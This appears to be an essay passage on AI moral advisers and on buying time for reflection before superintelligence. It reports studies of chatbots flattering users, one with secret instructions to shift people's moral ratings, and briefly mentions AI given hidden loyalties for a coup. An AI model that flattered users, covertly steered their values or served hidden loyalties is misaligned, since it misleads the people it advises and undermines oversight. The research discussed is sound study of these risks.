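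Giubilini and Savulescu argue that AI advice based on a person's own moral standards would respect and even strengthen her autonomy. Such advice would help people who fall short of their standards through ignorance or haste, but it would do little for people whose standards are wrong. For example, an owner who believes that only humans matter would receive advice, consistent with that belief, to go on deleting his digital workers.

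*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, 2020) proposes software that mostly asks questions. It might ask a user why he thinks only humans matter, point out a gap in his answer or supply a fact he lacked, and then leave the conclusion to him. Forethought's reflection coach is an assistant of this kind. Such an assistant can help users examine their principles as well as how they apply them, but it can also steer them, since someone has to decide which questions it asks.

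Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER that gives the user an opponent. They designed it for "radical moral disagreements", such as those over abortion, which people feel so strongly about that many avoid discussing them. These disputes may have no middle ground, and each side may already be reasoning consistently from its own values, so the tool only tries to show the user what the disagreement is about.

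The design follows John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion in *On Liberty*. An opposing view may be right, or it may contain part of the truth. Even if it is entirely wrong, people who argue against it learn why they hold their own view, which might otherwise become "dead dogma". None of these benefits requires the two sides to agree. A conversation has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic from a fixed list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a particular war was justified.
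2. An AI agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of an opponent, including the opponent's core values and the commitments they would never give up.
4. A third agent argues from this profile. It also asks questions, and tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about values.
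5. Other models analyse the transcript. They show the user where the two sides agreed, how far the user admitted uncertainty, and which values came up most.

The separate profile is there because chatbots tend to drift towards the user's views. An opponent improvised during the conversation might soon start agreeing with the user, or merely reverse the user's own phrases.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. People might come to prefer arguing with software to arguing with each other, because it poses less risk to their friendships. They might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched in their views, or find it distressing. They might adopt the software's summary of their values as their own, including its wording. The opponents might represent only a narrow range of moral views, and the tool might encourage people to look for technical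 fixes to social problems. The prototype can't look up evidence, so it may fail to correct a user who gets the facts wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether it clarifies users' values.

### How easily advice moves people

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers were for the sacrifice and others against it. They then showed people one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley dilemma, in which a bystander can save the five either by diverting the trolley or by pushing a stranger into its path.

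In both versions, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who had read an argument against it. Knowing that the argument came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without advice. Many of them could have been right, since advice doesn't change everyone's mind, but some must have been mistaken, because the judgements people thought they would have made on their own also leaned towards the advice they had read.

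Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. Less attentive readers may be harder to influence. Still, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a similar effect in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's did, though some decisions hardly changed, particularly those based on negative emotions.

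AI advice seems to have more influence when it includes reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, tested 165 people in Russia on 18 trolley-type dilemmas. Some participants joined a video call with six people secretly working for the researchers, who all gave the same unpopular answer on most of the dilemmas. Others heard the same answers from what they believed was an AI system, with or without a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

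A single synthetic voice giving a brief argument had nearly as much influence as six people. But the six people gave no reasons, and one human with a good argument might have done as well as the synthetic voice. The "AI" was also a set of recordings that a researcher played, so the experiment shows how people respond to something they believe is AI, not how persuasive any actual model is.

These experiments measured judgements immediately after the advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured them after two weeks. They had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, on a nine-point scale. For four of these, each person then spent five minutes with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating. After the other four,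 they chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of the other cases stayed about the same.

One problem with this design is that the chatbot always argued high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate the same case again. A few minutes of further thought might have the same effect. The comparison cases started near the middle of the scale, so they would show little of this movement. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that exclude this explanation, but the evidence would be more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some moderate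 ratings towards the extremes.

Anyone who learns from advice changes their mind, so a change of mind isn't a sign of harm. The 2022 result is more worrying because ChatGPT gave contradictory answers to the same question, and both kinds persuaded people.

### Whether people can recognise good advice

People often rate AI's moral advice above that of humans. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to ones written by undergraduates. However, a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's writing style.

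*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

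In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) reduced the effect of style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. Their 187 raters included a panel of academics and clergy. When raters had to choose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing who wrote which, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5% of the time, a preference that could easily be chance in such a small group.

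In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from AI, and 72.6% chose the human. Other participants read advice from both. When the sources were labelled, 53.2% preferred the advice from Appiah, the human expert, compared with 46.3% when they were not. Distrust of AI advice may therefore fade quickly once people try it. This is some evidence against MacAskill's guess that society will rely on such advice too little, at least where individuals can choose for themselves.

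All of these ratings measure how good the advice seems. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder studied the choices themselves. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people often prefer doing nothing to acting in a moral dilemma, and language models showed this bias more strongly. The models also had a "yes–no" bias that people do not have, so their advice could depend on how someone worded the question. For example, a model might answer no if a nurse asked whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and also answer no if she asked whether she should keep quiet about it.

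Each answer could come with a sensible, well-written explanation, so someone who read only one would have no reason to rate it poorly. Newer models reason better about philosophy, as their scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index show, and may have less of this bias. The only easy way for a user to check is still to ask the same question twice.

### Flattery and persuasion

An assistant that agrees with its users can make them feel that they have reflected when they have only heard their own opinion repeated. To measure how often models side with users, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

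Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One endorsed the user's behaviour about as often as commercial models did, while the other disapproved of it. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in a conflict, 50% of participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical advice.

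Telling people that the advice came from AI did not protect them, and neither did making its tone more machine-like. People trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "honest".

However, this experiment compared flattery only with criticism, so it can't show whether flattery made people more self-righteous or criticism made them humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their main study, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or discussed personal problems twelve times over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Most of the problems involved something unwise that the user had done or was considering.

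The flattering chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility compared with the neutral one. In a separate study of 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These results suggest that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism. If so, removing flattery would achieve little unless something challenged the user instead. But Ibrahim and colleagues measured blame, not willingness to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also noticed that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral chatbot may also mislead someone who has behaved badly.

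In the three-week study, users of the flattering chatbot did become less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people. It would matter if flattery gradually drew people away from friends who challenge them, but nobody has observed this over months or years.

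Developers can reply that flattery is a fault in particular products that they can train out, and CONSIDER's opponent shows one way to design against it. But users may prefer the flattery. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering chatbot, mostly because it understood them best and was easy to talk to. A company that sold the most challenging assistant could lose customers to its rivals.

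An honest assistant that never flatters and always offers the best argument it can find may still persuade people of things that are false. Reasons let users check the advice, but in the Russian experiment a sentence or two of reasoning made people follow unpopular answers more closely, so reasons do not reliably make people more critical.

### Whether people would come to think alike

If a few models advise everyone, people's moral views may become more alike. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that the newer of two versions of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian advice, and points out that any such tendency could affect a whole society's morality. An update to a popular model changes the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive, possibly overnight, while a change in a newspaper columnist's views reaches only the column's readers.

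A model can also judge the morality of an act differently from its users. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of how two older models and 940 people rated 60 kinds of behaviour. The models' ratings correlated with the human ones but differed clearly from them for 52 of the 60 behaviours. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. They also used only a small part of the scale. Someone who adopted these ratings might stop distinguishing shabby acts from terrible ones.

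People's views would converge faster if AI advice were more consistent. Inconsistent advice is worse for each person, but it preserves disagreement. Suppose 40% of people hold a minority view, everyone consults a model once a year, and one in ten people who hear the opposing view adopt it. If the model always sides with the majority, the minority shrinks to about 14% in ten years. If the model picks a side at random each time, as ChatGPT did in 2022, the minority grows to about 47%.

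Flattery would preserve disagreement too, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone gives opposite advice to people with opposite views. The worries about flattery and sameness therefore partly exclude each other. A model can't endorse whatever its users already think about abortion and also lead them all to the same view. But it might confirm people's opinions on subjects where they hold strong ones, and give everyone the same opinion on subjects where most people have none, such as population ethics or the status of digital minds.

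Defenders of a common adviser can say that agreement is good when the shared view is right, as with today's widespread agreement that slavery is wrong. But agreement is evidence that a view is right only when people reach it somewhat independently. If a billion people had all consulted one model about digital minds, their agreement would be little better evidence than the model's own opinion, though it could easily look like the moral convergence that supporters of reflection hope for.

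An adviser that worked from each user's principles, as Giubilini and Savulescu propose, would leave more variety in moral views. However, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite Leuenberger's argument that a personalised adviser may narrow users' moral development because it extrapolates cautiously from what they already believe. Leuenberger prefers a general adviser that presents competing views.

All this is still largely extrapolation. Researchers have shown that advice can change individuals' moral judgements and that models have tendencies of their own, but none of these experiments measured whether views across a population become less varied after people start using the same model.

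### Whether people would lose the skill

People who let AI do their moral thinking may become worse at it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related argument that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. Similarly, a manager who follows excellent advice on whom to lay off may act fairly without understanding why the decision was fair. If the advice stops or someone tampers with it, the manager may not notice anything wrong.

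The best evidence of lost skill comes from other fields. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had become used to AI help with colonoscopies. Without it, these doctors found precancerous growths in about 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. Moral judgement may also be harder to lose than the ability to spot a small growth, because people practise it every day with their families and colleagues.

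No experiment described here tested whether people reason worse about moral questions after months of AI advice. Three weeks of flattery did not change people's intellectual humility, but that is a short period, and humility is only one part of moral judgement.

At least for now, losing the skill of moral judgement is more worrying than losing a skill like long division, which machines do better. People need moral judgement to decide whether an adviser deserves trust. Bentham's Bulldog would not hand major decisions to AI until philosophers had judged it better at philosophy than they are, and a society whose moral judgement had decayed would struggle to make that comparison.

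A better reply is that an assistant can help people practise the skill instead of replacing it. *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Valdemar Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when AI phrased its explanations as questions. Fischer and colleagues then took a system that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work and added questions for the doctor, such as whether the prediction had changed their initial judgement, and why.

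Six spine specialists mostly did not find the questions helpful for reflecting on their decisions, because they already considered the factors involved. They thought the questions might help beginners, or remind a tired doctor at the end of the day to check something. The study was very small and concerned medical decisions, but it fits the contrast between the students in the ethics classes and the ethics professors. Like the ethics classes, Socratic assistants may be most useful to people who have hardly begun to think about a question.

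Questions can mislead too. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write questions, a few referred to measurements that were not in the patient data. A moral assistant could similarly ask a user why she still trusts her sister after being lied to, even though nobody had lied to her.

### What a better assistant would do, and how to test it

These findings suggest that an assistant should ask for the user's view and reasons before offering its own, so that the user can later see what has changed. Asking may also help in itself, since a chatbot that only asked questions improved the discussion that followed in the group experiment by Li and colleagues. When a question affects other people, the assistant should also present their side, even to users who would rather not hear it. Making this an optional setting would probably fail, because most people in the choice experiment preferred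 flattery.

To avoid the yes–no bias, the software could run each question in several wordings and warn the user if the answer changed. It could also have a model from another company write the opposing case, which might make the advice less uniform if the two companies trained their models differently. Labels and explanations are worth having for other reasons, but developers should not count on them to keep users critical. Researchers have not yet tested most of these features, alone or together.

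Satisfaction surveys can't test them, because people like being flattered. Asking users whether the assistant influenced them is not much better, because many of Krügel and colleagues' participants misjudged this. Fischer and colleagues propose a questionnaire about the process, such as whether a tool helped someone compare options. The questionnaire would be more informative alongside a test of what people can do.

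In one such test, researchers could write two arguments for the same conclusion, one sound and one with a hidden error, and have the assistant present one at random. If the sound argument persuaded 30% of users and the flawed one persuaded 28%, users' judgement would be playing little part in their changes of opinion. If the sound argument still persuaded 30% of people who had used the assistant for two months, but the flawed one persuaded only 10%, those people would have become better judges of arguments. The error could be one of fact or logic, so researchers would not have to settle the moral question first.

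Another test would take the assistant away after several months and have its users face new dilemmas on their own. Three other groups would face the same dilemmas: people who had used a neutral chatbot, people who had written down their thoughts without help, and people who had done nothing. If the assistant's users gave worse reasons than the writers, they would have lost some skill because of the assistant, even if they had made good decisions while they had it. The researchers could also check whether the users' answers had become more alike than the writers'.

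Researchers should also look at behaviour. A month after a user talks to an assistant about a quarrel, they could ask both people involved whether anyone has apologised and whether the quarrel is over. The other person's account matters because the user may have described the quarrel unfairly from the start. When a farmer asks about chickens, or an owner asks about digital workers, researchers would have no such account. They would have to check whether the assistant raised the interests of the chickens or workers at all, and whether the user then did anything differently.

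## Whether reflection can be done in time, and how it compares with other ways to improve the future

Tests like these take months, and changing what people care about may take much longer. If superintelligence arrives first, even a very good way of reflecting could come too late to affect the biggest decisions.

### How long reflection takes

Physical limits leave plenty of time for reflection. Distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach as the universe expands, but in *The Precipice* Ord put the loss at only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, humanity would lose 0.0002% of what it could reach during ten thousand years of reflection, and 0.02% during a million. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he said humanity could take millions of years at most before losing an appreciable fraction of the future, though ideally he would use thousands. Getting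 everyone to hold off from irreversible steps for that long is the hard part, and Stocker doubts that people could keep it up for 10,000 years without harming themselves or their environment.

In 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. By November 2026, Torges had the impression that thinkers in the field took seriously the idea of finishing such reflection in weeks or months, because AI could do so much of the work. MacAskill's debate would total 100 trillion person-years of thought. A trillion AI systems, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, would match that in one year.

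But this measures only the quantity of thought. If each round of ideas has to build on the last, running more systems in parallel doesn't help much. Systems a hundred times as fast as people would still need a century to get through a debate that would take people 10,000 years.

Torges has a different objection, which would apply however fast the AI systems were. He divides reflection into "learning", which means forming more accurate beliefs about facts, and "becoming", which means changing what one values and how one decides. AI could speed up learning enormously. People could benefit at once by deferring to it, or more slowly by trying to understand its findings. Torges expects deference to become normal because the systems would keep being right and people who deferred quickly would get ahead of those who didn't.

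AI may hinder people who try to keep up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. Participants did better with AI help, but those who lost it after about ten minutes then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The tasks did not involve moral questions. Liu and colleagues blame assistants that give instant, complete answers, so a tool that made its users do more of the work might not have this effect.

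Becoming someone with different values is harder to speed up. Suppose the owner who deletes his digital workers has an AI simulate a thousand copies of him, each of which reflects for forty years. The copies may disagree, and then he has to choose which to trust. Even if they all conclude that he should stop, he knows what he would come to care about but does not yet care about it. Torges gives the example of someone who learns that a more whole version of himself would give up his thirst for revenge, but who still wants revenge. Torges thinks a person's values change only if he goes through the reflection himself.

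The AI could instead predict what the owner will decide. To be accurate, the prediction must still be true after he hears it. Either he would have made that choice anyway, or he makes it because of the prediction, in which case the AI has in effect decided for him. He can't avoid the problem by handing the decision over, because he must still choose between an AI that acts on his present values, one that acts on the values he would reach through reflection, and one that follows the moral truth even if he hates it.

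Torges thinks much of this holds even if AI could quickly discover moral truths, because wanting to act on them takes either deep understanding or a trained character.

Torges argues convincingly that a report of someone's future values can't replace the process of acquiring them, but less convincingly that this process takes on the order of a human lifetime. Some people change within weeks of having a child or losing a parent. Someone whose mind ran on a computer at a thousand times normal speed could live through forty years in about two weeks. The limit may therefore apply only to biological humans, although they would then have to decide whether to follow people who had changed much faster than they had.

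Torges thinks AI can still help with becoming, as a mentor, friend or artist does. A good mentor can save someone years, but a bad one can mislead them for just as long, so people will have to learn to tell the two apart.

MacAskill thinks a responsible decision might take thousands of years if people insist on going through the whole process themselves, but perhaps only months if they are willing to defer to AI. So nobody can say in advance how much time humanity needs, because that depends partly on how much people are willing to defer.

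### Ways to buy time

MacAskill proposes starting with a short delay that people can extend. As AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the leading country might pause the most advanced development for one month. Leaders with better information and AI advice could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several more. The country could instead invite all others to a one-month convention on questions such as the rights of AI and the ownership of space. If a month proved too short, the delegates could adopt a one-year constitution and then renegotiate it.

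A one-month pause is much easier to ask for than a century-long one, but each renewal gives leaders a chance to stop. If they had a 90% chance of renewing the pause each month, its chance of lasting ten years would be less than one in 250,000. With a 99% chance each month, it would be about 30%. The plan therefore works only if a little reflection makes people much more willing to continue. MacAskill hopes it will, but leaders who see a rival catching up during the month may want to stop instead.

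Laws can also come with an expiry date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests this for decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make, such as what rights AI should have. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because mortality tables showed that most of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then. His reasoning would give strange results after superintelligence. If nobody aged, a generation might never pass, while a population of digital minds that doubled every month would consist mostly of newcomers within weeks. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But if that amount were equivalent to twenty years of thinking for minds a hundred times as fast as humans, the law would expire in about ten weeks, leaving human legislators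 very little time to discuss a renewal.

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that temporary terms can work. It began in the 1960s under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. Other countries joined partly because the first terms, which favoured the US, were temporary.

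The main obstacle is that those who benefit from a temporary rule may be strong enough to extend it when it is due to expire. Suppose a law makes digital workers property for ten years. By the tenth year, their owners may be the richest people in the world, and the workers still won't have a vote. The satellite network Intelsat is a mildly encouraging precedent, since the US gave up its majority of the votes in the final agreements, but control of a satellite network is much less to give up than control of superintelligence.

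A third proposal is to delay claims on space. Governments could ban some uses of space resources or require international approval for them. The rules might take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% of Earth's. A new treaty could also include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. Hardly anyone would object to this clause today, since few people expect to make such a trip.

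That is also why governments don't take the subject seriously. Most of the people who would negotiate a treaty think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. By the time they change their minds, settlement may be only a few years off, and one country may have a large lead. Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discusses why the US could have around 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying.

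A country in that position might be tempted to shut the others out. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that occupying the best orbits and lunar sites would raise a rival's costs by only 5% to 7%. Force would be far more effective. For roughly $150 billion to $390 billion, a country could set up orbiting interceptors to try to destroy rockets as they left today's launch sites. Running them for twenty years would bring the total to $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion, which the US could afford.

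*The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) reports that US officials confirmed in September that the country already has weapons in orbit. Parrack expects the US to build the means to close off space but refrain from using them. In principle, the same interceptors could enforce a delay that every country had agreed to, but other countries would have to trust the US to apply the delay to itself.

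Slowing AI down would postpone many of these decisions at once, but Forethought describes two main obstacles. If either the US or China slows down, the other may speed up in the hope of overtaking it. Limits on software are also hard to enforce, and better software alone might be enough for a huge jump in AI's abilities.

MacAskill is more hopeful than this suggests, because leaders already at the top have little reason to gamble on a new world order. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten the governments of both countries. Each country would also probably find out if the other cheated and could respond in kind, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This works only if cheating is detected before it produces a decisive lead. If a country could gain that lead in one month and its rival took two to notice, the rival would be too late to respond effectively.

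The US might also slow down without an agreement if it were far enough ahead. In October 2026 Forethought argued that the US lead is large enough, because its real advantage over China in computing power for AI is about ninefold. The US could, for instance, keep humans involved in each step of AI research and stop companies from pooling their chips, since pooling would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. But a country far enough ahead to slow down safely is also well placed to dominate everyone else.

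### Rival priorities

People who want to improve the long-term future could leave reflection to others and work on something more urgent. The most obvious alternative is preventing catastrophe, which mostly supports reflection. MacAskill expects that a war or pandemic that killed billions would make the surviving culture less cooperative, trusting and open-minded, and might destroy democracies, which would not necessarily return.

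The two aims conflict when a safety measure limits who may use or build AI. Someone who fears that misaligned systems will collude may want to restrict even helpful ones, which would leave people without AI advisers when they most need them. A single project to build superintelligence might be easier to make safe than several competing ones, but it would give a few people enormous power.

Preventing that concentration of power may deserve priority over reflection if there isn't time for both. A society with many centres of power can start reflecting late, while people under a permanent dictatorship can do so only if the dictator allows it. The work is also fairly well defined. Forethought lists three ways in which AI could enable a coup: developers could make systems loyal to one leader, give them hidden loyalties, or give a small group exclusive use of the most dangerous abilities. Governments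 could respond by requiring AI to obey the law, buying military AI from several suppliers, and testing it for hidden loyalties. Giving every citizen a good AI adviser would both support reflection and help prevent concentration of power. However, having more independent powers makes it harder to get them all to agree on a delay.

Shaping the character of AI systems is fast, since a few companies can change how their models behave within months, without persuading voters or signing treaties. It could also help if humans lose control of AI. This work supports reflection when it produces an adviser that asks the owner about his workers, but competes with reflection when the adviser gives everyone who asks the same predetermined answer, whichever side it favors.

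The last alternative is to put responsible people in charge, meaning people who are humble, competent, emotionally stable and not seeking power for themselves. They could improve many decisions, including ones nobody has foreseen. Some opportunities to do this are temporary. AI researchers now have a lot of influence through their choice of employer, and they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs. Voters, investors and journalists may keep their influence longer.

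Putting better leaders in charge also helps reflection, because they would probably listen to better advice. But supporters have to judge which leaders are responsible before much reflection has taken place, and they are likely to favour people who already agree with them. Leaders who win support by arguing in public are a safer choice than those who win it by private deals, because their success depends at least a little on whether they are right.

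### When reflection is worth most

A critic of the *Better Futures* series points out that the value of encouraging reflection depends on how likely people are to converge on the correct moral view. If they almost certainly will, it is better to work on survival. If they almost certainly won't, the logical course is to make sure one's own views prevail. Encouraging reflection makes most sense between these extremes.

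For example, suppose a programme of better reflection doubles the odds of convergence. If the chance was 50%, it rises to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. If it was 1%, it rises only to about 2%, and if it was 99%, to 99.5%. The gain from a starting chance of 50% is more than fifteen times the gain from either 1% or 99%.

However, someone can put the chance of convergence at 50% without being in the middle case. They might think there is an even chance that moral truth is so compelling that everyone will find it, and an even chance that there is none to find. Better reflection would then make no difference. It would help only if people might converge when they reflect well and fail to when they reflect badly. Like-minded groups tend to become more extreme, which gives some reason to think that the way people deliberate matters, at least over a weekend or a few weeks, though nobody has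 comparable evidence about centuries.

Even if people were certain to converge eventually, they might make an irreversible choice first, so giving them more time could matter as much as ensuring they survive. If they would never converge, they might still get much of what they want through moral trade. They would need to reflect to do this too, because people who don't know what they value can't tell a good trade from a bad one.

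### Seeking power instead

If convergence looks hopeless, a person might conclude that the best plan is to become as powerful as possible. In the Forethought paper *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this plan with working for everyone's benefit. They start with someone who has a billionth of all power, which is roughly half a million dollars when measured as a share of the world's private wealth.

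In the first world, there is almost no convergence. By this person's values, the future is on track to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they had all the power. They spend their life seeking power and end up with a hundred times as much as they started with, or about $50 million. This raises the future's value to one millionth of what it would be worth if they had all the power, a gain of about one part in a million.

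In the second world, humans, aliens and AI systems would broadly converge under good conditions. Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best. To add a millionth of the best future's value, the person would have to raise the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, or Flourishing by a little over 0.0001 points. Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that.

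Working on the problem could plausibly achieve more per person than seeking power, though not by a huge margin. If 1,000 people spent their careers on it and together raised Flourishing from 10% to 11%, each would have contributed eight parts in a million, eight times as much as the power-seeker. If it took 10,000 people, each would have contributed slightly less than the power-seeker.

The comparison also depends on how likely each world is. With 1,000 people, seeking power would still be the better choice for anyone who thought the world without convergence was more than eight times as likely as the world with it. MacAskill gives a further reason to focus on the world with convergence, though he calls this reason much more debatable. He suspects that if there were no convergence, his own considered values would be closer to common sense, so an ordinary pleasant future would satisfy him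 and less would be at stake. This reason wouldn't apply to a total utilitarian who expected to remain one.

The calculation gives people who are already powerful much less reason not to seek more power. Someone who could go from a ten-thousandth of all power to a hundredth, such as the head of a leading AI company, might gain 1% of the achievable value or more, over a thousand times what each of the 1,000 people achieved. But that person could also do far more than most to help everyone else reflect, so seeking power isn't clearly the better plan.

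Groups raise a similar problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that people might converge only with others like themselves, such as those who share their nationality or religion. If a country with a quarter of the world's power believed this about its citizens, it might expect to quadruple the value of the future by seizing the rest of that power. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of convergence is unlikely, but nationalists and religious believers may not find their reasons persuasive.

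MacAskill's other arguments against seeking power give such people stronger reasons for restraint. Other people will resist a plan that takes something from them, and may help with one that benefits them too. Someone who didn't know whose position they would occupy would want everyone to cooperate. And people who expect to use power nobly are often wrong about themselves. He does not consider these arguments decisive, since abolitionists and suffragists also had to build influence for decades.

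Even where the calculation works, it supports cooperation more clearly than reflection. If most beings would converge under good conditions, the most useful work may be to secure those conditions by preventing catastrophe, keeping power widely shared and delaying irreversible decisions. Better methods of reflection would take priority only if people could still go wrong under good conditions by thinking badly.
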